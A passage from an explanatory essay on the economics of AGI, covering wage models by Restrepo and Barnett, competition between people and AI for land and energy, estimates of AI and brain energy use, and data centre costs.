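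The present has features of both cases. The journalist Nick Lichtenberg thinks it looks more like the sudden one. His article on the chapter, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (2026), notes that some electricians in the United States were earning $260,000 a year, partly because of demand for data centres. But compute was scarce too, since rents for AI chips were rising, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with algorithms holding back automation in some kinds of work and compute in others.

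### Wages when AI also does science

The wage in the example stays at 5 partly because nothing improves after AGI except the amount of compute. Restrepo also considers what would happen if AI did scientific research. Research raises the level of technology, *Z*, which multiplies everything the economy produces:

*Y* = *Z* × *p* × ((1 − λ)*Q* + *C*).

Here λ is the fraction of compute that goes to research. Wages are now *Z* times what they would otherwise be, so they rise as technology improves.

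Ideas become harder to find as technology advances, and β measures how quickly. In the long run, the level of technology, *Z*, grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, technology and wages both grow by 10% a year. Output grows by 30% a year because the economy has better technology and more compute to use it with. Wages would double about every seven years, but the labour share would approach zero because output grows faster than wages.

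Restrepo's claim that supplementary work would not offer rising wages holds only while technology stands still. His formula for an economy with AI scientists implies that the ceiling on pay rises with *Z*. Korinek and Suh likewise find that automating innovation can raise the returns to labour as well as to capital. In Restrepo's model, this growth stays steady rather than becoming explosive, unless the growth of compute itself accelerates.

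### Work that AI might never do

People would do much better if there were still some bottleneck work that AI couldn't do. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional sport, which people value because human athletes compete. They think Restrepo could drop the requirement that AI can do everything, since output can keep growing as long as AI does enough kinds of work. In his slides, Restrepo doubts that sport and art are bottlenecks, since they compete with other entertainment. He adds that even an art form everyone considered priceless would support growing wages for only a select few.

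Physical work could employ many more people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends the model using roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that things people find effortless, such as seeing and handling objects, often take far more computation than mathematics or logic. If AI could never do some essential physical task, people would keep a positive share of income forever. In the two-task example, they would do all of task 2 and receive half of output. With a million units of compute, they would earn 50 each, and their wages would keep rising as compute grew.

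In Restrepo's model, the compute needed to automate work (α) already varies between kinds of work, although Bara presents this variation as a departure from Restrepo. Bara's new assumption is that some work would take infinite compute to automate or that compute stops growing. A very large but finite requirement only delays the outcome. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. AI becomes able to take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and workers receive half of income in between. Bara puts the labour share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17%, because the share falls gradually once AI starts doing physical work. If compute grew twice as fast, AI would be able to take over physical work after about 46 years instead of 92.

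Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will grow as reliably as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware progress, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

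They noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of learning unfamiliar rules, was only 16%. AI models have since scored far higher, so slow progress on that kind of reasoning is no longer a good reason to expect a long delay. The growth economist Charles Jones gives a different reason in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the economy's "weak links", the essential steps that hold everything else back.

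Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns to scale. People tend to spend differently as they grow richer, for example by buying more healthcare and education, so doubling every kind of work may not double its value to them. And if production needs materials that neither people nor AI can make more of, such as rare earth minerals, doubling compute and labour will not double output. The price of compute, measured in goods, could then keep falling, and wages would fall with it.

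## What changes when people and AI systems need the same land and energy

Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI because workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy.

### Why the zone stops protecting wages

Suppose an economy makes everything from labour and land. Before AI, each worker has an acre and produces $100 of goods a day. The landowner receives 10% of this income, or $10, and the worker receives the other $90. AI then adds the equivalent of 999 workers to every acre. Output per acre rises only about 500-fold, because all this labour shares the same land. If landowners still receive 10% of income, the rent on an acre rises from $10 to about $5,000 a day, and a worker's daily wage falls from $90 to about $45.

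A worker who moved to the zone could still produce $100 a day on an acre, but the acre would now cost $5,000. Nobody could afford to set up the zone, so it no longer keeps wages up. The reasoning in Restrepo's proof now sets a minimum only for wages and rents combined. The worker and the acre together earn $5,045 in the AI economy, far more than the $100 they would produce in the zone, even though the wage has halved.

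Restrepo argues in a footnote that AGI could not make people collectively worse off, even if it did nothing to expand the supply of land and energy, because people own these resources just as they own their labour. A worker who owned the acre would be rich, but one who rented it could not pay the rent on $45 a day.

### Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, makes a more general argument. It starts from a standard production function, which in slightly different notation is

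*Y* = *A* × *L*ˣ × *K*ʸ × *W*ᶻ.

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. *W* is land, or any other essential resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents *x*, *y* and *z* add up to 1, and each is the share of income that goes to its input. The wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is *x* × *Y* / *L*. Running more AGI has the same effect on wages as adding workers.

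Wages fall fastest if AI labour grows and nothing else does. If *x* is 0.6, multiplying labour by 1,000 cuts the wage to about 6% of its old level. Barnett thinks a shortage of ordinary capital could cause a crash like this soon after AGI arrives. The world's supply of compute has routinely doubled every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. But AI could help build railways and factories too, so he then considers what happens when labour and capital grow together.

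Doubling workers, machines and land together would double output and leave wages the same. But investment cannot add land. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *m* while land stays fixed, output grows by less than *m*, and the wage is multiplied by *m*⁻ᶻ, where *z* is the land share. With a land share of 0.1, a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital halves the wage, because 1,000⁻⁰·¹ is about 0.5, and a millionfold expansion cuts it to a quarter. Each doubling lowers the wage by about 7%, unless technology improves by about 7% in the same time.

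These falls are small for such large expansions, but they measure the wage in goods of all kinds, and food takes more land than most goods. Weil and Wilde's *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?* uses one third as a conservative figure for land's share of agricultural income. In Barnett's model, a thousandfold expansion makes labour 1,000 times cheaper relative to land. If land's share in farming is a third, the amount of food a wage buys falls by the cube root of 1,000, to a tenth of what it was. After a millionfold expansion, it falls to a hundredth.

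### Why wages might rise first

Barnett expects better technology to outweigh these losses for many years, even after companies deploy AGI widely. Technology did so after the Industrial Revolution, when innovation began to outpace population growth and wages rose well above subsistence. AGI could speed up innovation further by adding a vast number of researchers.

Recent evidence on human populations supports this optimism. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) compare the benefit of having more people to produce ideas with the cost of sharing natural resources among them. They cite estimates that a 1% larger population raises long-run productivity by 0.2% to 0.5%. The cost of sharing resources depends on the fraction of income that goes to natural resources, which is only about 3% and has shown no trend over the past half-century,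 even though the world's population doubled.

If the same estimates held for AI researchers, a thousandfold expansion would multiply productivity by 4 to 32. Even if scarce land halved wages, they would still be 2 to 16 times as high. But Eden and Kuruc restrict their conclusion to populations near those of the past, and a thousandfold expansion is far outside that range.

### Barnett's long-run case and his probabilities

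Barnett is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks innovation has physical limits. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He concludes that productivity growth must eventually slow. After that, adding AI labour and capital would keep pushing wages down, because land and energy would stay scarce and technology would no longer make up for that scarcity.

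Korinek and Suh find that a fixed resource can lower wages even if AI never takes over every task. In one simulation, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise forever. When they add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years. The fixed resource reduces the return on new capital, so investors eventually stop adding capital, while automation continues. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarce relative to capital, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

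Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance of falling below it within 100. He allows for regulations that protect workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and reluctance to trust AI with management and government. His estimates cover only wages, and he is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could have other income.

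His argument from physical limits does not by itself justify the second figure. It rules out constant productivity growth for 30,000 years, but he thinks technology is still far from its limits. For wages to fall below subsistence by 2125, AI would probably have to multiply faster than improvements in technology could offset. With a land share of 0.1, technology that improves by 3% a year offsets growth in labour and capital of about 34% a year, but for food, with a land share of a third, it offsets only about 9%. His forecast is therefore much easier to believe if food production keeps needing a lot of land.

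### Whether other inputs can replace land

Barnett's production function also assumes that when rent rises by 1% relative to other costs, producers use 1% less land for each unit of labour and capital. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution between land and these other inputs is always 1. This keeps land's share of income constant.

Weil and Wilde use a more flexible function that allows other values. With a land share that starts at 0.1 and no change in technology, their function implies that the wage changes by a factor of

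[0.9 + 0.1 × *m*^((1 − σ)/σ)]^(1/(σ − 1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and *m* is again the growth in labour and capital. Small differences in σ matter a great deal when *m* is large.

| Elasticity of substitution | Wage after a thousandfold expansion | Wage after a millionfold expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% of its old level | 90% |
| 1 (Barnett's function) | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 4% |
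| 0.5 | 0.01% | Almost nothing |

If land is easy to replace, its share of income shrinks as the economy grows, and wages fall by at most a tenth. If it is hard to replace, landowners eventually receive nearly all income. Eden and Kuruc likewise find that a larger population could reduce income per person if natural resources are hard to replace and become much scarcer than they have been.

Weil and Wilde estimate an elasticity of about 2 from differences between countries, and cite an earlier estimate of 2.02 from American data for 1909 to 1958. Those figures support the top row of the table, but they come from economies where land and energy were far less scarce than they would be after a thousandfold expansion. An elasticity of 2 also implies that an economy could produce without any land or natural resources. That is impossible for food and computation, which both need energy, so the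 elasticity would probably fall as these resources became very scarce.

### How this differs from Malthus

Barnett compares this future with the world before the Industrial Revolution, as the economist Thomas Malthus described it. Good farmland was scarce and technology improved slowly, so population growth drove wages down until most people could barely live on them.

Weil and Wilde divide Malthus's theory into two claims: higher living standards make the population grow, and a larger population lowers living standards because more people share the same fixed resources. They find that the first claim no longer holds, since population growth now falls as countries get richer. The second still matters in some poor countries, though the effect is modest. A country where natural resources provide 30% of income would be about 26% richer per person if it had half as many people.

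Companies have a reason to build another AI system whenever it would earn more than it costs, so a richer economy could lead to more AI systems even if human families stayed small. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* describes a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which people and AI systems both need scarce resources to survive and multiply. Because AI systems could multiply faster than human populations, which take decades to double, they could use up the gains from better technology much sooner than people ever did.

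In the conference presentation *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) models output as depending on human labour, machine labour and something neither can reproduce, such as land or energy. Unproductive machines only compete with people for resources. More productive machines can benefit people, because they add more to output than they use up. Even then, Korinek identifies the scarcity of irreproducible resources as what endangers humanity.

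Ricardo described a floor under wages in Malthus's world. When pay fell too low to live on, workers died, and labour eventually became scarce enough for pay to recover. Barnett points out that AGI would remove this floor, because more AI could replace those who died. Wages could then stay as low as the cost of running AI, even if that was too little to feed a person.

### How expensive energy can become before wages fail

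Neither Smith nor Barnett calculates how high energy prices could rise before people could no longer live on their wages. The following calculation is not from either of them, and its figures are only illustrative.

Let *p* be the price of a kilowatt-hour (kWh). Let *a* be the energy AI needs to do one person's daily work, and let *k* be the other daily costs of having AI do that work, such as chips and maintenance. Let *h* be the energy a person needs each day to live, including the energy to grow food and heat a home.

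The daily wage cannot exceed the person's replication cost, which is *pa* + *k*. Living costs at least *ph* a day. Wages can therefore cover the cost of living only if

*ph* ≤ *pa* + *k*.

If AI needs less energy than a person, so that *a* is less than *h*, this means that

*p* ≤ *k* / (*h* − *a*).

Suppose a person needs 48 kWh a day, and an AI system can do the same work with 12 kWh and $20 of other costs. Wages can then cover living costs only if the price of energy is at most $20 / (48 − 12), or about $0.56 per kWh.

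| Price of energy per kWh | Most a person can earn per day | Cost of the energy a person needs per day |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $21.20 | $4.80 |
| $0.30 | $23.60 | $14.40 |
| About $0.56 | $26.67 | $26.67 |
| $1.00 | $32.00 | $48.00 |

Higher energy prices raise the maximum a person can earn, because they make AI more expensive too, but they raise the cost of living faster. At an energy price of *p*, a person can buy at most *a* + *k*/*p* kWh with a day's pay. As energy becomes more expensive, this amount falls towards *a*, the 12 kWh that AI needs to do the same work, which is a quarter of what the person needs.

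If AI needed at least as much energy as a person to do the same work, higher energy prices alone could never push the wage ceiling below the cost of the person's energy. Barnett expects AI to eventually need less. Even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain, AI would not get tired or lazy, and could have better memory and concentration, so it would do more with the same energy.

Meeting the condition doesn't ensure that people can live on their wages. They might earn less than the ceiling, and they need things besides energy. If those cost another $10 a day, the highest affordable energy price would fall from $0.56 to $0.28.

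Better technology could leave people worse off if the supply of energy were fixed. Suppose it raises the value of a day's work to $44, whether a person or AI does it. AI's owners could then pay up to $2 per kWh, because the 12 kWh AI uses to do that work would cost $24 and its other costs are $20. If competition for energy pushed the price that high, a person would also earn $44 a day but would need $96 a day for energy alone. The wage would buy more of the goods that had become cheaper, but not enough energy to live.

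### How Smith and Barnett can both be right

Much of the apparent disagreement between Smith and Barnett about whether comparative advantage protects workers depends on *k*, the part of AI's cost that is not energy. Smith describes a world in which *k* stays high because chips are scarce. If *k* were $100 a day in the example, wages could cover a person's energy at any price up to about $2.78 per kWh. A chip shortage would also limit how much AI could run, and so how much energy its owners would want to buy.

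Barnett describes a world in which investment has ended the chip shortage and the remaining limits are resources that people also need. If *k* fell to $2, wages could cover a person's energy only if it cost no more than about $0.06 per kWh. As *k* approached zero, almost any energy price would be too high.

Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* also allows for the outcome Barnett describes. In his 2026 introduction, he writes that the real economic danger is that AI will take the land and energy people need, rather than their jobs. He compares this danger to the situation on the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He bases his hope that chips will stay scarce on Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed much less, so he infers that something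 other than energy makes compute expensive.

That could remain true for some time, but it is unlikely to be permanent without a legal limit. Korinek and Suh treat chips and chip factories as capital that investment can reproduce, unlike land, minerals or sunlight. They expect compute to earn very high returns at first, perhaps for a long time, and then no more than other capital. Making chips also takes energy. If AI and robots took over the whole process, a larger share of *k* would be energy costs, which would rise with the price of energy.

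### Whether AI would expand the supply

The main reply to Barnett is that AI would also help people produce more energy and use land better. Restrepo gives this as one reason to think AGI has limited scope to make workers less valuable, even when other resources are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* likewise suggests that AI might overcome one resource limit after another, much as people have so far avoided running out of fossil fuels. People use only a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and there is far more energy beyond Earth.

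This is a good reply as long as companies can keep building power plants at a steady cost. Competition would then keep the price of energy close to that cost, however much AI used. If new plants could supply any amount at $0.05 per kWh, the 48 kWh a person needs each day would cost $2.40. Wages could cover that if AI's other costs were at least $1.80.

But a larger supply protects people only if it keeps the price down. If companies ran out of good sites or materials for power plants, AI's owners could buy up the added energy, and the price could rise even as the world produced more energy than ever. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models energy demand that grows by 15% a year with AI and 2% without it. In the model, growth continues until energy resources become scarce, and the paper describes collecting solar power in space as the obvious next step.

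At 15% a year, energy demand would grow a thousandfold in about 50 years, compared with about 350 years at 2%. Even if the world now used only a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, demand growing at 15% a year would equal all of it in about 66 years. These growth rates are assumptions of the model, and demand growth would probably slow as energy became more expensive. Still, if AI kept expanding at that rate, a huge untapped supply might last only decades.

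Land is harder to expand than energy. Solar farms can compete with crops for space, although solar power in orbit would avoid this, and better farming could produce more food per acre. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) gives another reason automation might not raise rents. In its model, cheaper automated goods raise the rent on a fixed resource only if people spend less on those goods in total, leaving more money to bid for the resource. If people buy so much more at lower prices that their total spending on the goods stays the same or rises, rents stay the same or fall. However, automated production in this model uses none of the fixed resource. If production needed land and energy, buying more automated goods would also increase competition for both.

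Korinek and Suh describe two opposing effects on wages but don't model them together. Automated research can raise wages, but they expect fixed resources to eventually hold back both production and research. How long wages could keep rising before then depends on how much more AI can produce per acre and kilowatt-hour, and on how quickly its owners expand it.

The new supply would also have to arrive in time. If companies built data centres faster than power plants, energy could for several years be too expensive for people living on their wages, even if it later became cheap. They would need savings or outside support to get through those years.

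## How much energy people and machines need to do the same work

In the earlier example of energy prices, a person needs 48 kWh a day and an AI system can do the same work with 12 kWh. Higher energy prices alone can push wages below the cost of living only if AI needs less energy than a person for the same work. For office work, AI probably already uses less energy than the average person uses in total, though often more than that person's body alone uses. There is much less evidence about physical work.

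### What people use

A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. That is 2.4 kWh a day per person, and about 800 gigawatts for eight billion people.

People use far more energy to produce food, heat buildings, travel and make things than their bodies use. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts the world's primary energy use at 177,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kWh) in 2024. Primary energy includes the part of each fuel that engines and power stations lose as heat. This averages about 60 kWh per person per day, or 25 times what the body uses.

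These statistics measure how much energy people use, not how much they need to survive. Survival takes more than 2.4 kWh a day because growing and cooking food also takes energy, but many people in poor countries live on much less than 60 kWh. The 48 kWh in the earlier example is therefore high for survival alone.

Only a small part of this energy goes into work. *MADP* (2026), a paper on automated document processing, assumes that an office uses 160 kWh per square metre a year and that each worker takes up 10 square metres, which comes to about 6.4 kWh per worker for each of 250 working days. An employer who replaced the worker with AI could save the office energy, but the worker would still need food and a warm home.

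### Food or electricity from the same hectare

A hectare that yields 3.5 tonnes of wheat a year, roughly the world average, produces about 38 kWh of food energy a day. That would feed 16 people if they ate nothing else and wasted nothing. In practice, the world uses about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person and twice as much pasture.

A solar farm on the same hectare would produce about 2,400 kWh of electricity a day, averaged over the year and allowing for gaps between the panels. This is more than 60 times the energy in the wheat. The electricity would sell for $120 a day at $0.05 per kWh, and the wheat for about $2 a day at $220 a tonne. Much of the $120 would go towards the panels, but AI's owners could still easily outbid farmers if they needed the land. They would probably use deserts and rooftops first, because solar panels don't need fertile soil.

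### How much computing a brain does

One way to estimate the energy AI needs is to start with the brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of answering that question.

Carlsmith most trusted the method that estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. He found answers between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. Another method takes the computing power needed to approximate what one part of the brain does, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. He gave this method less weight, partly because it is unclear what that part does and how closely the rest of the brain resembles it.

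A third method sets an upper limit on how much the brain can compute, using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature. The limit holds if the brain's computing involves erasing information, as ordinary computing does.

Carlsmith concluded that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10%. He stressed that the science is far from settled and that the right software might be very hard to create. Restrepo's range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ is higher than Carlsmith's best guess.

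Copying a brain in detail could take much more computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom from 10¹⁸ operations a second, for a network of simulated neurons, to 10²⁵, for a simulation that includes the brain's metabolism. But an AI system only has to do a person's work, which may not require imitating the brain.

### From operations to kilowatt-hours

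Suppose 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough for a machine to do the same work as a person. The H100 chip can do up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second for each watt, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that efficiency, the machine would need about 710 watts.

A data centre also has to power servers, networks and cooling. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for this, which brings the total to about 1.8 kilowatts. Over an eight-hour working day, the machine would use about 14 kWh. The person needs food and heating for all 24 hours, but the machine can do someone else's work for the other 16.

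This calculation assumes that the chip always runs at its peak speed, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If the machine averaged a third of its peak speed while drawing full power, it would need about 43 kWh to do the same work.

The 14 kWh also leaves out the energy used to make the hardware. Running the machine continuously for four years would take about 63,000 kWh. Making the chip and its share of the data centre would add about a tenth to that, assuming it took 6,000 kWh. The increase would be larger if companies replaced their chips sooner.

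The answer depends most on the estimate for the brain. The table uses the H100's peak speed and leaves out the energy used to manufacture the chip. The last two columns show how long chips would take to reach 48 kWh and 2.4 kWh if their efficiency kept improving by 40% a year. The first figure is what the person needs in the earlier example, and the second is the energy the body uses.

| Operations a second | Power, including cooling | Energy per 8-hour day | Years to reach 48 kWh | Years to reach 2.4 kWh |
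|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 18 watts | 0.14 kWh | Already below | Already below |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.8 kilowatts | 14 kWh | Already below | 5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 180 kilowatts | 1,400 kWh | 10 | 19 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 gigawatts | 14 million kWh | 37 | 46 |

The 40% is a past trend and may not continue. Chips have already improved since the H100, which dates from 2022. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, reports that NVIDIA's newer B300, at its lowest precision, uses about a quarter as much energy per operation as the H100. With that chip, the 14 kWh would fall to less than 4 kWh.

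### What AI systems use on real tasks

AI can now do enough office work to allow a more direct estimate. A simple chatbot question takes little energy. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for its Gemini model, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A day of office work involves much more than answering one such question. Our World in Data cites an estimate of about 50 watt-hours for one request to an AI agent that reasons through a task, and *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites 33.8 watt-hours for a long GPT-5 prompt.

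*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses AI companies' prices to estimate the energy AI needs to do a full day's work. It assumes that a day's work takes about 12 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At $1.40 per million, these cost about $17. If 60% of that pays for running the model, and 12% of the running cost is electricity, the electricity costs about $1.20, which buys 20 kWh at $0.06 per kWh.

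Hausfather's own records suggest a much lower figure. In eight weeks, his AI coding agents processed 3.2 billion tokens and used about 170 kWh, or 3 kWh a day. At the same energy per token, 12 million tokens would take about 0.6 kWh. Hausfather counted the tokens from his computer's logs but estimated the energy per token, because Anthropic, which runs the model, does not publish that figure. His plausible range for the eight-week total is 70 to 330 kWh. About 96% of the tokens were text that the agents were rereading, which he assumed takes a tenth as much energy as new text.

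The estimates of 0.6 and 20 kWh differ thirtyfold because each author converts tokens into energy differently. Neither author had a meter reading from a data centre.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compares AI's energy use with hours of human work in many occupations. Based on its figures, AI uses about 0.1 kWh to do eight hours of a general manager's work, 1.5 kWh for a lawyer's and 12 kWh for an office supervisor's. These figures are rough because they are based on only five tasks per occupation. The AI's work also matched or beat the human's in just one of the five supervisor tasks, so much of that energy went into inferior work.

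All these estimates are well below the 60 kWh that the average person uses. They leave out the energy lost in generating electricity. A gas power station burns about 2 kWh of fuel to make 1 kWh of electricity, but doubling even the highest estimate gives only 40 kWh. However, the estimates cover work that AI can already do, which may be the easiest to automate. The forum essay suggests that work requiring more judgement could take hundreds of millions of tokens a day. Using 100 million tokens would take about 5 kWh at Hausfather's figure for energy per token and 170 kWh at the essay's.

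### Robots and physical work

A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of mechanical power, or 0.6 kWh over eight hours. An electric motor could do the same work with about 0.7 kWh, less than a third of the energy the labourer's body uses in a day. A humanoid robot would need more because it also has to move its own weight. If it drew 500 watts on average, it would use 4 kWh in eight hours.

Controlling the robot could take more energy than moving it. Bara cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for tasks such as handling objects and navigating a room. If the robot carried chips as efficient as the H100, computing at the low rate would add about 6 kWh over eight hours. The high rate would require 710 kilowatts, far more than a walking robot's battery could supply, so a data centre would have to do the computing.

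The high figure is probably too pessimistic. It includes detailed simulations of physics, which engineers use mainly to train robots, and the same training can serve many robots. Still, these are assumptions rather than measurements of robots that can do a labourer's whole job.

In many physical jobs, people already operate machines. A lorry burns about the same amount of fuel whether a person or a computer drives it. Automation replaces only the driver, so the comparison is between the driver's energy needs and the computer's.

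### What would have to improve

If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, AI running on an H100 already uses less than 48 kWh a day, but it would have to become about six times as efficient to match the body's 2.4 kWh. If 10¹⁷ are needed, it would have to become 30 times as efficient as the H100 to reach 48 kWh and 600 times as efficient to reach 2.4 kWh.

Improvements outside the chips can provide some of this. Better software can do the same task with fewer operations, and data centres can use less energy for cooling or keep their chips busier. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that better hardware and software together cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold each year. Energy use per task may have fallen even faster. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that it has recently dropped at least tenfold a year.

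These rates apply to tasks that stay the same, but companies keep giving AI harder ones. The International Energy Agency adds that reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text tasks. We therefore can't infer from progress on old tasks how much energy AI will need when it first learns to do a surgeon's or a plumber's work.

### When energy could become scarce for everyone

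AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Our World in Data, or 0.5% of the 31,800 TWh generated worldwide. The IEA's main projection is that they will use 465 TWh in 2030. But Ostrovsky notes that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year. If AI's electricity use also doubled every year, it would reach about 5,000 TWh in 2030 and exceed the world's 2025 electricity generation by 2033.

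The forum essay estimates that AI would need about 20,000 TWh a year to do as much work as the entire human workforce, and about 11,000 TWh to do half as much. It assumes the world could add 1,000 TWh of generation a year, or 4,000 TWh by 2030. On those figures, replacing half of all human work by 2030 would cause a severe electricity shortage. At Hausfather's rate, the same work would take less than 400 TWh, less than all data centres used in 2025.

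Companies could supply even the full 20,000 TWh given time, so a shortage at this scale would come from slow construction rather than a lack of energy. Solar farms would need about 23 million hectares, which is roughly the area of the United Kingdom and equal to about 1.5% of the world's cropland. Nuclear power would use much less land but would take about 2,500 large reactors, almost six times as many as operate today.

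But if AI keeps multiplying after matching the human workforce, a thousandfold expansion like the one in Barnett's model would use about 20 million TWh a year at the essay's rate. Earth receives about 75 times that much energy from sunlight, but solar farms would need 23 billion hectares to supply the AI, and the planet has only about 15 billion hectares of land.

Waste heat would also become a serious problem, because almost all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. Spread over Earth's surface, 20 million TWh a year is about 4.5 watts per square metre. This is slightly more than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which would raise temperatures by about 3°C. Solar farms on the ground would add less heat than this, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Nuclear plants and satellites that beamed power down to Earth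 would add all of it.

Data centres in orbit could avoid this by releasing their heat into space. They could also collect far more energy, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. That doesn't settle whether powerful AI systems would leave that sunlight for people. Genewein and colleagues warn that rockets could damage the ozone layer and that crowded orbits raise the risk of collisions. Companies would also have to launch the equipment cheaply enough to compete with building on Earth.

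All these thousandfold figures are extrapolations from an uncertain estimate. At Hausfather's rate, AI would need about a thirtieth as much energy, and the waste heat would be about 0.15 watts per square metre.

### How efficient computing can become

At room temperature, Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, a rough assumption, chips could become about 250,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take about 37 years.

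Chips will probably stop improving before then, because their signals have to be strong enough to stand out from random thermal noise. If matching a person took 10²¹ operations a second, even chips at the limit would need slightly more than 48 kWh a day with the same overhead for cooling. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go beyond the limit, and better software could reduce the number of operations.

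More efficient AI would not necessarily leave more energy for people. Hausfather notes that AI chips do about 150 times as much computing per joule as in 2016, yet AI's total energy use has kept rising. Efficiency also lets AI's owners pay more per unit of energy. In the earlier example where a day's work was worth $44, they could afford $2 per kWh. If AI needed a tenth as much energy and the work kept its value, they could afford $20.

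## What the markets for chips, electricity and investment show so far

AI companies currently spend far more on chips and buildings than on electricity, which suggests that the main limit on AI is still one that people do not face. But data centres compete with the rest of the economy for power and investment, and their owners can afford to pay much more for electricity than households can.

### What a data centre costs

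Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion, substations and other power infrastructure for $0.4 billion, and computing equipment for $5.6 billion. Such a campus runs close to full capacity day and night and uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes.

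At full load, the campus uses about 1.75 billion kWh of electricity a year, which costs about $105 million at $0.06 per kWh. If the campus lasts five years, it costs $1.64 billion a year, so electricity makes up about 6% of the total.

Other figures support the estimate of $8.2 billion. The property company JLL forecasts that data centres will cost $11.3 million per megawatt to build in 2026 (Quartz, 2026), close to the $11 million that Van Nieuwerburgh assumes. His figures also imply that the campus holds about 100,000 AI chips. Fortune (2026) gives a price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, so the chips would cost $2.5 billion to $4 billion, which leaves a plausible amount for servers, networking and storage.

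The five-year life is reasonable for chips but too short for buildings and substations. The table shows how electricity's share changes under other assumptions. All the figures leave out staff and maintenance.

| Assumptions | Campus cost per year | Electricity cost per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts five years | $1.64 billion | $105 million | 6% |
| Building and power works last 20 years | $1.25 billion | $105 million | 8% |
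| Building and power works last 20 years, and investors earn 10% a year | $1.78 billion | $105 million | 6% |
| Everything lasts five years, and electricity costs twice as much | $1.64 billion | $210 million | 11% |
| Building and power works last 20 years, and equipment costs a quarter as much | $0.41 billion | $105 million | 20% |

Electricity is a small share in every row except the last, which comes closest to Barnett's world, where investment has ended the chip shortage.

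### Who can pay more for electricity

The campus spends about $0.06 on electricity and $0.94 on everything else for each kWh it uses. In the earlier example, AI uses 12 kWh to do a person's daily work. At this campus, the costs of that work other than electricity would be about $11 a day. Wages could then cover the 48 kWh a person needs as long as energy cost less than about $0.31 per kWh, five times the assumed price. With the cheap equipment and long-lived buildings in the last row of the table, the limit would fall to about $0.08, only slightly above the assumed price.

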